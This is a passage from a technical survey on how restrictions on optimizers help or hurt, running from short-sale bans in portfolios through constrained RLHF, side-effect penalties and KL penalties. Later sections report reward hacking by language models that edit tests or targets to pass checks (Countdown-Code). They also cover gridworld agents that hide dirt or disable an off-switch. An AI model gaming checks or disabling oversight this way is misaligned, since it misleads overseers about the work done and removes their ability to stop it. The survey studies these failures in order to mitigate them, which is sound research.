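Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explain why banning short sales can help even when the ideal portfolio includes them. Green and Hollifield (1992) had argued that if one dominant factor drives returns, the ideal portfolio has extreme negative weights even without estimation error. A ban should then increase risk, but the evidence often showed that it reduced risk.

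Consider an investor who ignores returns and minimizes only the estimated variance w′Sw, where w is the list of weights, which sum to 1, and S is the estimated covariance matrix. With no short sales, the solution satisfies

Sw = λ₀ · 1 + λ,

where 1 is a list of ones, λ₀ is a number, and λᵢ is zero for every asset held and at least zero for the rest. Now subtract λᵢ + λⱼ from the estimated covariance of each pair of assets i and j, and 2λᵢ from each variance. The same weights then minimize the adjusted variance without any ban. The ban therefore acts like a reduction in the covariances of the assets that the optimizer wanted to sell short. Those assets tend to have high estimated covariances, and the highest estimates in a noisy sample are usually too high.

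Suppose the data suggest that two assets have variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 5. Without restrictions, the minimum-variance portfolio holds 133% of the first asset and −33% of the second. A ban on short selling leaves only the first asset, the same portfolio an unrestricted optimizer would choose if the estimated covariance were 4 and the second variance 7. If all three original estimates are correct, the ban raises the portfolio's variance from 3.67 to 4. If the variances are correct but the true covariance is 3, the ban lowers it from 5.44 to 4. The ban helps whenever the true covariance is below about 4.6, so a modest overestimate of the covariance is enough to justify it.

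Jagannathan and Ma found that with the ban in place, the ordinary sample covariance matrix performed almost as well as more sophisticated estimates. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang (2019) later corrected the proof of the original paper's second proposition in *A Note on "Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios"*. The equivalence above is the original paper's first proposition.

### Equal weights against 14 optimized rules

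DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 rules on seven datasets of monthly returns. Each month they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return the following month. They measured performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. No rule was consistently better than equal weights.

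The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft for three datasets. The ratios in the hindsight column come from weights chosen using the whole record, so no investor could have achieved them.

| Dataset | Markowitz rule with hindsight | Markowitz rule in practice | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
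| US portfolios sorted by company size and value, with four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

With short sales banned, the Markowitz rule still had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six datasets reported in detail. Minimizing variance under the same ban gave a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six. The draft's results section reports one of these differences as statistically significant, but its introduction reports none.

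The practical rule with the best overall ranking on Sharpe ratio was even more restrictive. It minimized variance but required each asset to have at least half of an equal share, so a portfolio of ten assets had to hold at least 5% in each. Like the cap on a biased agent, this restriction left some discretion.

DeMiguel and colleagues also derive how much data the unrestricted rule needs. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the average returns, the rule is expected to beat equal weights when

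S\*² − S_eq² > N/M.

Here S\* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, S_eq is that of the equally weighted portfolio, N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. The left side measures the potential gain from optimizing. The right side measures the loss from noise, which grows with each return the investor has to estimate and shrinks as data accumulate. With monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.20 and 0.12 and 25 assets, the investor needs 977 months of data, or about 81 years, for the gain to exceed the loss.

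When the covariances are also unknown, even more data is needed. For values typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues estimate more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. Investors usually use 60 or 120 months. With enough data, the restriction would hurt performance, whereas a biased agent would still want to overshoot even with more data about the state.

These results do not show that equal weights are best. With around 380 months of test returns, a monthly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.05, so a significance test can easily miss an improvement that would matter to an investor. The Markowitz rule also looked especially bad because the researchers rescaled its weights to sum to 1. When the original weights sum to nearly zero, rescaling produces absurd positions. In one dataset, the weights ranged from about −3.8 million percent to 970,000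 percent. But DeMiguel and colleagues report similar conclusions when the investor can also hold a risk-free asset.

Researchers have since proposed at least 13 optimized rules and reported that these rules outperform equal weights. They tested the rules in different settings, and the results depend on the datasets and the length of the record, so it is still unclear whether optimizing works better than equal weights.

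A complete ban on short sales can also leave a portfolio concentrated in too few assets. A looser alternative is to limit total exposure, the sum of the weights' absolute values. If every estimated variance and covariance is within e of its true value, the error in a portfolio's estimated variance is at most e times the square of its exposure. Under a ban, exposure is 1, so the error is at most e. An investor who sells 30% short and holds 130% has an exposure of 1.6, which makes the maximum error 2.6 times as large as under a ban. In the two-asset example, the unrestricted portfolio has an exposure of 11.7, which makes it 137 times as large.

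## Constrained reinforcement learning and side-effect penalties

A designer who cannot list every forbidden option may still be able to measure a quantity that should stay within bounds, such as how harmful a reply is. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on that quantity and lets the optimizer choose any policy that meets it. A designer who does not know which effects matter can instead use a side-effect penalty, which lowers the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings.

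### Constraints and learned multipliers

A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions. The agent maximizes its expected return v₀ on one of them, while its returns on the others must reach thresholds:

maximize v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, N.

For a cost, the inequality points the other way. The usual method gives each constraint a weight μᵢ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and solves

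max over π, min over μ ≥ 0, of v₀(π) + Σᵢ μᵢ · (vᵢ(π) − θᵢ).

Training alternates between updating the policy to raise this weighted sum and changing each multiplier by a learning rate times θᵢ − vᵢ(π). The multiplier of a violated constraint therefore keeps rising until the policy meets the threshold. If the policy exceeds the threshold, the multiplier falls, but never below zero. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that take both images and text as input, instead updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive.

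Suppose an assistant can give a full answer, with reward 1 and cost 1, or a cautious one, with reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost may not exceed 0.3. The best policy gives the full answer 30% of the time. No fixed weight on cost reliably produces this policy. With a weight below 1 the assistant always gives the full answer, with a weight above 1 it never does, and at exactly 1 every mixture scores the same. If the weight is a learned multiplier, it moves back and forth around 1, and the policy switches between the two answers. The policy's average over training can approach the 30% mixture even if the final policy always or never gives the full answer.

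A KL penalty removes the tie. If the base policy gives each answer half the time and the penalty has weight β = 0.2, a cost weight of 1.17 produces the 30% mixture exactly. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses the general form of this solution. Under a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes r₁ subject to a minimum average of r₂ is the earlier optimum with r₁ + λ · r₂ as the score, where λ is the multiplier. The constrained optimum is therefore also the optimum for some fixed weight. With the constraint, the designer sets the strength of the restriction as a limit on a measured quantity instead of as an exchange rate between two rewards.

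### Stopping each proxy at its peak

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop optimizing each proxy at the score where further gains begin to lower true value. They call this score the proxy point.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One proxy, METEOR, measures how closely the line matches the one in the transcript, counting synonyms and phrasing as well as exact words. The other, the intent score, is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise. An average of six other measures, three of overlap with the transcript and three of diversity, stood in for true value. They chose these six to make overoptimization occur, not to model human preferences,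 so the experiment tests whether constraints can make use of a peak in true value but gives no evidence of how common such peaks are.

When they trained on either proxy alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The proxy score at that peak can be the wrong threshold, because training on one proxy also changes the other. Suppose true value is −(a − 5)² − (b − 5)² for proxy scores a and b, both starting at 0, and training on either one raises the other half as fast. In a run on a alone, true value peaks at a = 6, because until then the gain from a higher b outweighs the loss from overshooting a. Likewise, a run on b alone peaks at b = 6. Thresholds of 6 for both give a true value of −2, while thresholds of 5 give the maximum of 0.

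To allow for this correlation, Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both proxies. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the peaks of the separate runs. They then compared four ways of using these values as thresholds with ordinary PPO training on a fixed weighting of the proxies.

| Variant | What the policy maximizes | Constraint on each proxy | Result |
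|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the proxy scores to their thresholds | None; fixed weights on squared distances | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the proxies | At or below its threshold | Stayed below the thresholds, but training was unstable |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the base policy | At or above its threshold | Second best; overshot the intent threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the base policy | Equal to its threshold | Best at the end of training |

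The multipliers in ξ-PPO can become negative, so training pushes a score back down after it overshoots. Because μ-PPO's multipliers cannot fall below zero, the score may keep rising as a by-product of other changes.

Each side of the comparison had ten preliminary runs, used either to choose fixed weights or to locate the proxy points. ξ-PPO remained more stable than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long. Lowering the thresholds by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower, and raising them by 10% brought overoptimization back. Thresholds from the fitted surface worked better than those from the separate runs.

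Finding the thresholds this way takes about 1.4 million training steps, including the preliminary runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for them within a single run of 256,000 steps. They used the Nelder-Mead algorithm, which needs no gradients and keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. The algorithm proposes a new pair, ξ-PPO trains the policy towards it, and the resulting evaluation score determines the next proposal. The search did well, although it sometimes settled on a local peak. The range of achievable thresholds was small, so the initial candidates may already have included a good pair.

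All these methods need some access to true value. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training occasionally to ask human raters. They acknowledge that a designer who can do that can also stop training when the ratings fall. The constraints are more useful with several proxies, because these may reach their proxy points at different times.

### What a fixed proxy score leaves open

A later test with larger models was less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and measured true value with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Constrained PPO kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not show when overoptimization begins,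 and report that the multipliers caused instability.

Policies with the same proxy score can differ greatly in true value. In the earlier example with one glitch in 1,000, best-of-19 has an expected proxy score of 2.0 and a true value of 1.81. Among policies with that proxy score, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy returns a glitch 15% of the time and has a true value of only 0.45. Its divergence is 0.76 nats, compared with 2.0 nats for best-of-19. ξ-PPO aims for the policy with the smaller divergence, so its objective would select the worse policy here.

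Dai, Chen and colleagues argue for restricting the policy to responses like those on which the reward model was trained. They trained the reward model both to score its training responses and to predict the next word fragment in them. They call a response unsupported if it contains a fragment that this prediction rules out. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses and 58.1% of those between unsupported ones. Their method, a form of pessimism, gives unsupported fragments the lowest possible value and does not change the values of other fragments. It achieved the highest gold score at all three proxy sizes.

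### A separate model for harm

Constraints can also apply to a quantity that the main reward leaves out. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each one safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, where a cost above zero means the response is harmful. Separating the questions made the crowdworkers agree with one another more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

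The original goal was to maximize reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a limit on every response, so the method limits the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin.

Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model's responses harmful before the three rounds of training and 2.5% afterward. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. The constraint was not the only cause of these improvements, because each round used new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had elicited harmful responses.

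Dai, Pan and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the learned multiplier. If training had reached the optimum under a KL penalty, some fixed weight would have matched the learned multiplier. So the multiplier's advantage must come either from how training proceeded or from finding a useful weight that they did not test.

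### Averages that hide harmful responses

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint, but the second response is harmful. They trained one model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and the usual constraint did not make it any safer.

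Their alternative replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a response earns no credit for being safer than necessary. The average is then zero only if every response the policy can give is safe according to the cost model. The penalty weight rises while any violations remain and never falls, though in practice they cap it.

The table compares this method with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which uses DPO to train for one objective and then the other. The first column uses the cost model released with Safe RLHF. That cost model also supplied the training signal for the rectified penalty.

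| Model | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before training | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Rectified penalty | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The two columns use different prompts, so the lower figures from GPT-4 do not by themselves show that the cost model is too lenient. But Safe RLHF scores better than SACPO under the cost model and worse under GPT-4, as one would expect if training had exploited errors in the cost model.

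*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that strengthen the constraint, one by requiring the limit to hold with high probability and the other by constraining the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates a response.

The theory of these methods is still mostly about averages. Latham and Moharrami stress that their guarantee covers the expected reward over a known distribution of prompts. It does not cover individual prompts or responses, or changes in the kinds of prompts users send.

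### The cost model as another proxy

Latham and Moharrami also point out that preference data cannot set an absolute threshold, because they determine only the differences between scores. The designer therefore has to fix the zero point another way, as Safe RLHF does with safe and unsafe labels. Setting the limit relative to the base policy's average score avoids this problem, but the designer then has to know how safe the base policy is.

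If the estimated average cost is known to be within b of the true average cost, tightening the limit by b ensures that the policy meets the original limit. As with a reward model, more data reduces the cost model's sampling error but not errors from anything the model cannot represent.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which Safe RLHF's cost model seemed to react to keywords. The model classified as unsafe a reply that advised a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. It did the same with a refusal to help steal government data, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Such a constraint gives an optimizer an incentive to avoid these words even where they would make an answer safer.

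They also argue that training on rankings can push the scores of harmless responses above zero. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons that rank one harmless response as worse than the others could outweigh its label. This argument does not fit the training loss that Dai, Pan and colleagues published, which counts the labels of both responses in every comparison. If the scores can vary freely, that loss is lowest when every harmless response scores below zero. The keyword errors must then come from something else, such as limited data or how the network generalizes.

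Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on safety labels alone and report about 92% agreement with human judgments. They label any content that could help with misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so the cost model introduces its own errors where such content would be legitimate.

They also replace the learned multiplier with a fixed-weight penalty on the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a weight of R_max/ε keeps the excess at the optimum to at most ε, since the penalty for a larger excess would be greater than the whole range of rewards. The theorem also allows rewards down to −R_max, with twice the weight. This method removes the multiplier's oscillation, but it still limits only the average cost.

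### A cleaning robot with a known gap

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) studies a case in which the cost measures the proxy's error exactly. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid can remove dirt from four cells by carrying it to a bin, one load at a time, or can hide it under a rug. The proxy counts cells that do not look dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. The cost is 1 for each cell covered, plus 1 if the robot is still holding dirt at the end. Each piece of dirt that leaves the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so over an episode

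proxy gain = true reward + cost.

If the designer caps the cost at K, the true reward is therefore at least the proxy gain minus K in every episode, and not only on average. With a penalty of weight λ, the agent's objective, apart from terms that help it explore, is

proxy gain − λ · cost = true reward + (1 − λ) · cost.

At λ = 0, hiding dirt earns as much reward as delivering it and takes less work. At λ = 1, the objective is the true reward. In this setting, a designer who can measure the cost has already fixed the misspecification. If the cost didn't count dirt hidden under rugs, the robot could still hide all the dirt there without penalty.

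Osei trained one agent on the proxy alone and another with a penalty of λ = 2. The first agent covered two cells and delivered no dirt, while the second covered no cells and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei also describes the second policy as free of abandonment, but its recorded cost of 1 with no cells covered means the robot ended the episode holding undelivered dirt.

The penalty may not explain the whole improvement. The penalized agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the other agent never received. In an earlier version, new experience eventually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward then fell back towards that of the unpenalized agent. Both agents were trained and tested on a single layout.

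### Penalties on side effects

A cost signal requires the designer to know which behaviour to penalize. Side-effect penalties are for the case discussed earlier, in which the proxy omits attributes that nobody has listed. They give the agent the reward

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where s′ is a baseline state that represents what the world would otherwise be like, and d measures how far the actual state departs from it.

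Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the departure by the states that the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the journey takes. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever arriving. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

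d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

A simpler measure, 1 − R(s; s′), depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has to break one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking 99 more. In one of their test grids, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it either way prevents an exact return to the start, but pushing it into a corner also makes many other states unreachable. A measure has to count these other states to penalize the corner push more.

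Relative reachability penalizes breaking 100 vases more than breaking one, but the difference can be small. Suppose each vase is either intact or broken, and the agent can break vases but not repair them. Breaking one makes half of all states unreachable, so at γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. Breaking 100 gives a penalty of almost 1. When ten are already broken, breaking an eleventh reduces average reachability by only about 0.0005, although the owner may value it as much as the first.

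Attainable utility preservation measures change by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest return on Rᵢ that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

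R(s, a) − λ · [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ].

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards, which must not be negative. These rewards need not resemble what the designer wants, because actions such as breaking equipment or pushing a crate into a corner interfere with many goals at once. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore probably still be able to pursue the right one after the designer corrects the reward.

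Turner and colleagues tested this on small grids where an agent could cause side effects such as trapping a crate, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. They drew the auxiliary rewards at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that as few as five were enough. To measure performance, they gave 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for causing the side effect.

The penalty uses the absolute change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, so it discourages gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off-switch can earn more on almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. But the penalty also treats useful improvements, such as repairing a machine, as side effects.

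### What to compare the agent's effects with

The choice of baseline can create new incentives.

| Baseline state | What the agent is compared with | Possible unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing a useful effect after collecting the reward |
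| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Missing effects that appear later |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the starting-state baseline with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state is unreachable and the agent is penalized. To avoid the penalty, an agent with an unrelated goal takes the sushi off the belt, although it could reach that goal just as quickly without interfering.

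The inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 0.1 per step and 15 steps remain, putting the vase back on the belt can avoid nearly 1.5 points of penalties, and the agent keeps the reward for rescuing it.

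Stepwise inaction penalizes each action only once, when the agent takes it, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by putting the vase back or by cleaning up a spill it caused. If the penalty measures absolute changes in attainable utility, cleaning up can even incur a second penalty. The rule therefore removes an incentive to undo bad effects along with the incentive to undo good ones.

Side-effect penalties need extra calculation to capture delayed effects. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. At a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives an attainable return of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The basic version of the method failed this test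 because the difference is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give about 250. A remedy is to simulate the agent doing nothing for several steps after each choice and compare the results, which requires a model of the environment.

### How large the penalty should be

A penalty must be large enough to prevent harmful side effects and small enough to allow the effects the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues contrast an agent that can walk around a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A strict constraint against irreversible change would rule out the omelette, however much the designer wanted it, whereas a penalty can permit it.

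Suppose breaking either the vase or an egg reduces average reachability by 0.5, the detour around the vase costs 0.1 points, and the omelette is worth 1. The agent takes the detour if the penalty weight β exceeds 0.2 and makes the omelette if β is below 2, so any value in between achieves both. Now suppose the proxy mistakenly awards 3 points for breaking the vase. Protecting it requires β above 6.2, and at that weight the agent no longer makes omelettes. The penalty can therefore protect the vase without preventing the omelette when the proxy ignores the vase, but not when it rewards breaking the vase with more points than the omelette is worth.

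In Turner and colleagues' grids, a weight λ above 1 prevents the agent from completing the task. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary return to zero, so the penalty equals λ and the net reward is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent behaves usefully. In the omelette example, this procedure would stop just below β = 2, a weight that protects the vase from the omission but not from the 3-point error.

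*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety and no guarantee on how often violations occur. The agent also has to learn the best achievable return for every auxiliary reward, which adds computation to training. Even with a well-chosen weight, the penalty covers only harms that change what the agent can do later. A padded answer or a false promise to a customer may not change what the agent can do later, and neither measure would then penalize it.

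## When restriction lowers true value

A side-effect penalty strong enough to protect the vase can also stop the agent from making an omelette. Other restrictions can lower true value too. Capping selection does so when the proxy's errors are normal and independent, and the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues gave up about 26% on average. A pessimistic optimizer passes over good options that the data barely cover. The loss is easiest to measure on checkable tasks, where a program compares a language model's final answer with a known solution and the proxy is usually close to true value.

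### Training without a KL penalty

Two training recipes removed the KL penalty on such tasks. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning to reason at length can move far from the base policy, so limiting that distance is unnecessary. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's first reasoning model, adds that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, so calculating it is not worth the compute needed to run a copy of the base policy.

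Neither recipe tested this change separately. DAPO's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, rose from 30% to 50% through five other changes, one of which loosened a different restriction. GRPO, the algorithm behind both recipes, limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of each token (word fragment). With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to certainty. Raising the limit on increases to 28% let unlikely reasoning steps gain more probability in each round, and the score rose from 36% to 38%.

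Ackermann and colleagues did test the KL penalty separately. The experiments described earlier used a language model as the grader, but they also trained on the same arithmetic problems with an exact rule for checking answers. The table shows accuracy with that rule.

| Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
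| 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy at both model sizes, whereas with the language model as grader it had raised the larger model's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. The task and the policy were the same, so whether the penalty helped depended on the quality of the proxy. The gradient penalty helped in every case, so some restrictions can help even when the proxy is accurate.

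In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues also found that lower KL weights, between 0.05 and 1, gave higher accuracy on competition mathematics. But the penalty stabilized otherwise unstable training when the responses came from a version of the policy several updates old, which is common in large training runs because it saves time.

Developers treat the penalty differently. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it, while Kimi's kept it for stability. ProRL, another 2025 recipe, also kept it, and used the periodic resets described earlier to stop the penalty from dominating the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) sets the weight by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) recommended a weight of at least 0.001, because in some runs the reward kept rising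 while scores on a held-out test fell, typically between steps 100 and 300.

Some of the evidence for keeping a KL term is about terms that penalize distance from a recent version of the policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO's error grew during training without such a term when the reward came only at the end of a task. In *ReNCE* (2026), removing a similar term lowered average accuracy. These terms limit how fast the policy changes, but it can still end up far from where it started.

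A KL term may also preserve older skills. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model forgot much of its mathematical reasoning when part of the KL term was removed. But training without a KL penalty does not always cause forgetting. Mistral's model, trained without one, improved from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024, and its scores for following instructions and calling software functions rose slightly.

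### A poor base policy

In Ackermann and colleagues' table, the KL penalty lowered the score by 7.9 points when the base policy scored 3.0%, but by only 0.5 points when it scored 37.5%. A policy with more to learn has to move further from the base policy, so a penalty on that distance lowers its score more. The 3.0% may understate the smaller model's ability, since an automatic check can reject a correct answer in the wrong format, but learning the format also requires moving away from the base policy.

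The formula for the optimal policy shows how the loss in true value depends on the starting policy. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, optimizing with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the starting policy's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). The next table gives the accuracy at the optimum.

| Weight β | Base accuracy 37.5% | Base accuracy 3% | Base accuracy one in a million |
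|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 19% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 82% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

A weight of 0.1 is nearly harmless on problems that the base policy sometimes solves, but it rules out most of the gain on problems that the base policy almost never solves. At a weight of 0.001, the odds can grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty puts no practical limit on where training can end. A penalty that small can still slow or steady learning, but it does little to prevent a hack if training runs long enough to find one.

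### Hacking a checkable reward

A program that checks answers exactly can still be a flawed proxy. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One held the numbers, the target and a space for the model's solution, and the other held the test. The proxy was 1 if the test passed, and the true reward was 1 only if the solution reached the original target with the original numbers. A model could therefore raise the proxy by changing the target or by making the test accept everything.

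When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy, only two learned to cheat, and the others improved at the puzzle. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model and repeated the training. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that relied on cheating. Qwen2.5-7B then cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never did. Cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%.

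Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but their effects on true reward differed greatly.

| Remedy | What the designer needs | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cheating examples before fine-tuning | One exact check of a fixed data set | About 0.78, the highest |
| Lower reward for detected cheating | A detector running throughout training | Recovered and kept improving |
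| Mild instruction not to alter the tests | Knowledge of the loophole | About 0.4 |
| Strict instruction not to alter the tests | Knowledge of the loophole | Fell to 0 |
| Telling the model to cheat in training, then removing the instruction | Knowledge of the loophole | Fell early, then partly recovered |

A designer who looked only at the cheating rate could have chosen the strict instruction, under which the model solved nothing. The comparison covered one model and one task and did not include early stopping or different KL weights.

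The reward penalty took 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points off the reward for a detected cheat. Even under the largest penalty, cheating still earns 0.25, which is more than the expected reward for an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than a quarter of the time. Larger penalties worked better, reducing the rate of cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Detection was easy because every cheat involved changing a file. In general, a penalty that relies on an imperfect detector can select for misbehaviour that the detector misses.

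Many tasks are only partly checkable. In the instruction-following data behind *VerIF* (2025), about 78% of the requirements called for judgment and could not be verified by a program, and training on the program's checks alone worked poorly. Ackermann and colleagues describe a kind of reward hacking that occurred even with an exact checker. During unpenalized training on competition mathematics, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Because these changes are small and the checker made no errors, they could reflect unstable training rather than reward hacking.

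### Errors that help training

A restriction or correction that makes the proxy more accurate can still slow training down. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which outputs gain probability under policy gradient, the standard method for training language models on a reward. In their simplest model, each output has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a higher logit makes the output more likely. The logit of output y changes at the rate

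π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where r is the proxy reward. A good output that the policy rarely produces therefore gains slowly, even if its reward is the highest available. Shang and colleagues use this to sort the proxy's errors by their effect on training.

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect on true value |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may settle on the bad output |
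| A bad but common output gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall there |
| An output has the wrong score, but the score is below the starting average | Benign, unless the output is the best one |
| A very rare output has the wrong score | Benign if training is short enough |
| A mediocre but common output gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy avoids stalling there |

Suppose the policy gives a mediocre output, worth 0.8, 99% of the time and the best output, worth 1, the rest of the time. With an accurate proxy, the best output takes about 270 units of training time to reach a probability of one half. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the best output takes only 27 units. Shang and colleagues prove that when there are also bad outputs, such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best output is rare enough at the start. With an accurate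 proxy, the policy first moves towards the mediocre output, which makes the best one even rarer.

A KL penalty makes the accurate proxy look even worse in this example. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the accurate proxy gives the best answer only 7% of the time, because that answer's lead of 0.2 points multiplies its odds by e². Under the wrong proxy the lead is 2 points, so the policy almost always gives the best answer.

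The result for rare outputs supports the earlier point that training may never find a rare glitch, even if the KL-penalized optimum concentrates on it. But the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. In the simplest model, with the largest possible error, a glitch is guaranteed to change the trained policy by at most 1% (in total variation distance) after one unit of training time if its starting probability is below one in 2.2 million. For the same guarantee after two units, its starting probability must be below one in 49 billion. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so more common glitches may also be harmless.

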